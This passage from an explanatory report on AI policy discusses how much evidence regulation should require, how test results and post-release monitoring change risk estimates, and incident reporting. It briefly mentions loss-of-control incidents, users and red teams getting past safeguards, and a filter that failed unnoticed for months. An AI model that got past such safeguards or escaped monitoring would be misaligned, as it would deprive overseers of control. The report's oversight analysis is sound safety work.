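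Waiting for evidence works badly for rare catastrophes, because a decade without one is little evidence of how large the risk is, and the first clear evidence might be an epidemic. Microsoft argues that recent loss-of-control incidents have made once-hypothetical risks concrete, so waiting for evidence no longer means doing nothing.

In 2025, academics argued about how much evidence AI regulation should require. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warned that demanding too much evidence before regulating leads governments to neglect some risks. They compared such demands to the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' calls for more evidence, which had helped to delay regulation. Bommasani and colleagues, in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, argued that evidence should guide AI policy and that policy should help to produce evidence,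 for example by encouraging tests before release and protecting outside researchers.

The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. Casper and colleagues also wanted governments to begin with rules that help people identify and study the risks. Both groups could support a duty to disclose test results even when nobody has shown that a model is dangerous. They differ mainly in how much weight they give a lack of evidence as a reason to hold back other rules. The comparison with tobacco is imperfect because scientists already had strong evidence that smoking killed people, while the evidence for AI-assisted epidemics is mostly indirect. The comparison applies better to companies' control over the evidence, which METR's redactions illustrate.

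If people who disagree about releasing a model would make the same decision once they accepted the same probability of harm, their disagreement is about facts. If they would still decide differently, they disagree about how much risk is acceptable or who has the burden of proof.

| Dispute | What evidence could settle | What it could not settle |
|---|---|---|
| Biological safeguards in 2025 | How much the models helped novices, and how many legitimate questions the filters blocked | Whether researchers should accept restrictions while the danger is uncertain |
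| Mythos Preview | Whether it found more flaws than older models on the same budget | Whether the public should wait while selected companies repair their software |
| Anthropic's research speed | The rate of progress and AI's share in it | Whether an estimate of 1.5 to 2.8 should count as reaching a threshold of two |
| Mandatory testing | How well tests predict harm, and how long they take | Whether a release should go ahead after an inconclusive result |

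Better tests can make the second kind of disagreement matter less. Suppose one official wants developers to show that the chance of a dangerous capability is below 5%, while another would let governments intervene only above 50%. If the chance starts at 20%, two independent negative results from the test with a 70% detection rate lower it to 2%, and both officials would allow the release. A single positive result would instead raise it from 20% to 78%, and both would intervene. If the test has a 20% detection rate, two negatives lower the chance only to 15%, and the officials still disagree. A law that requires testing must therefore specify what follows from an inconclusive result, or the developer will decide by default.

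### Checks after release

The decision to release a model relies on assumptions that may stop being true. Users find new ways around safeguards, outsiders build better scaffolding, and a filter can fail without anyone noticing, as Anthropic's did for eleven months. Developers should test each filter on every route people use to reach the model, including contractors' accounts, by sending harmless prompts that should trigger it, and investigate any that get through. A daily check could have found Anthropic's failure within a day.

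Monitoring can also improve the original estimate. Suppose the developer released a model with a 7% chance of having a dangerous capability, and its monitoring has a 50% chance of detecting that capability within three months if it exists. If three months pass with no sign of it, the estimate falls to about 4%. The estimate stays at 7% if the monitoring was switched off or people avoided it.

A developer should decide before release which events would make it retest or restrict the model. It might repeat the main tests whenever someone publishes a better scaffold, or reduce access if a red team gets past a safeguard in less than a day. Without such commitments, the developer has to debate how to respond to each new finding when customers already depend on the model.

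Other organisations need to hear about failures too. Microsoft wants governments to require reports of defined critical incidents and to provide a protected way of sharing near misses. The distinction is useful because a company that expects punishment for every near miss has a reason not to look for them. Microsoft also proposes records that outsiders can verify, which would help investigators when a developer's own account is incomplete.

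None of these checks works well for a model with published weights, because the developer can't watch how people use copies on their own computers. The developer can still repeat its tests and warn others about what it finds, but it has to base the decision to publish almost entirely on evidence gathered beforehand.
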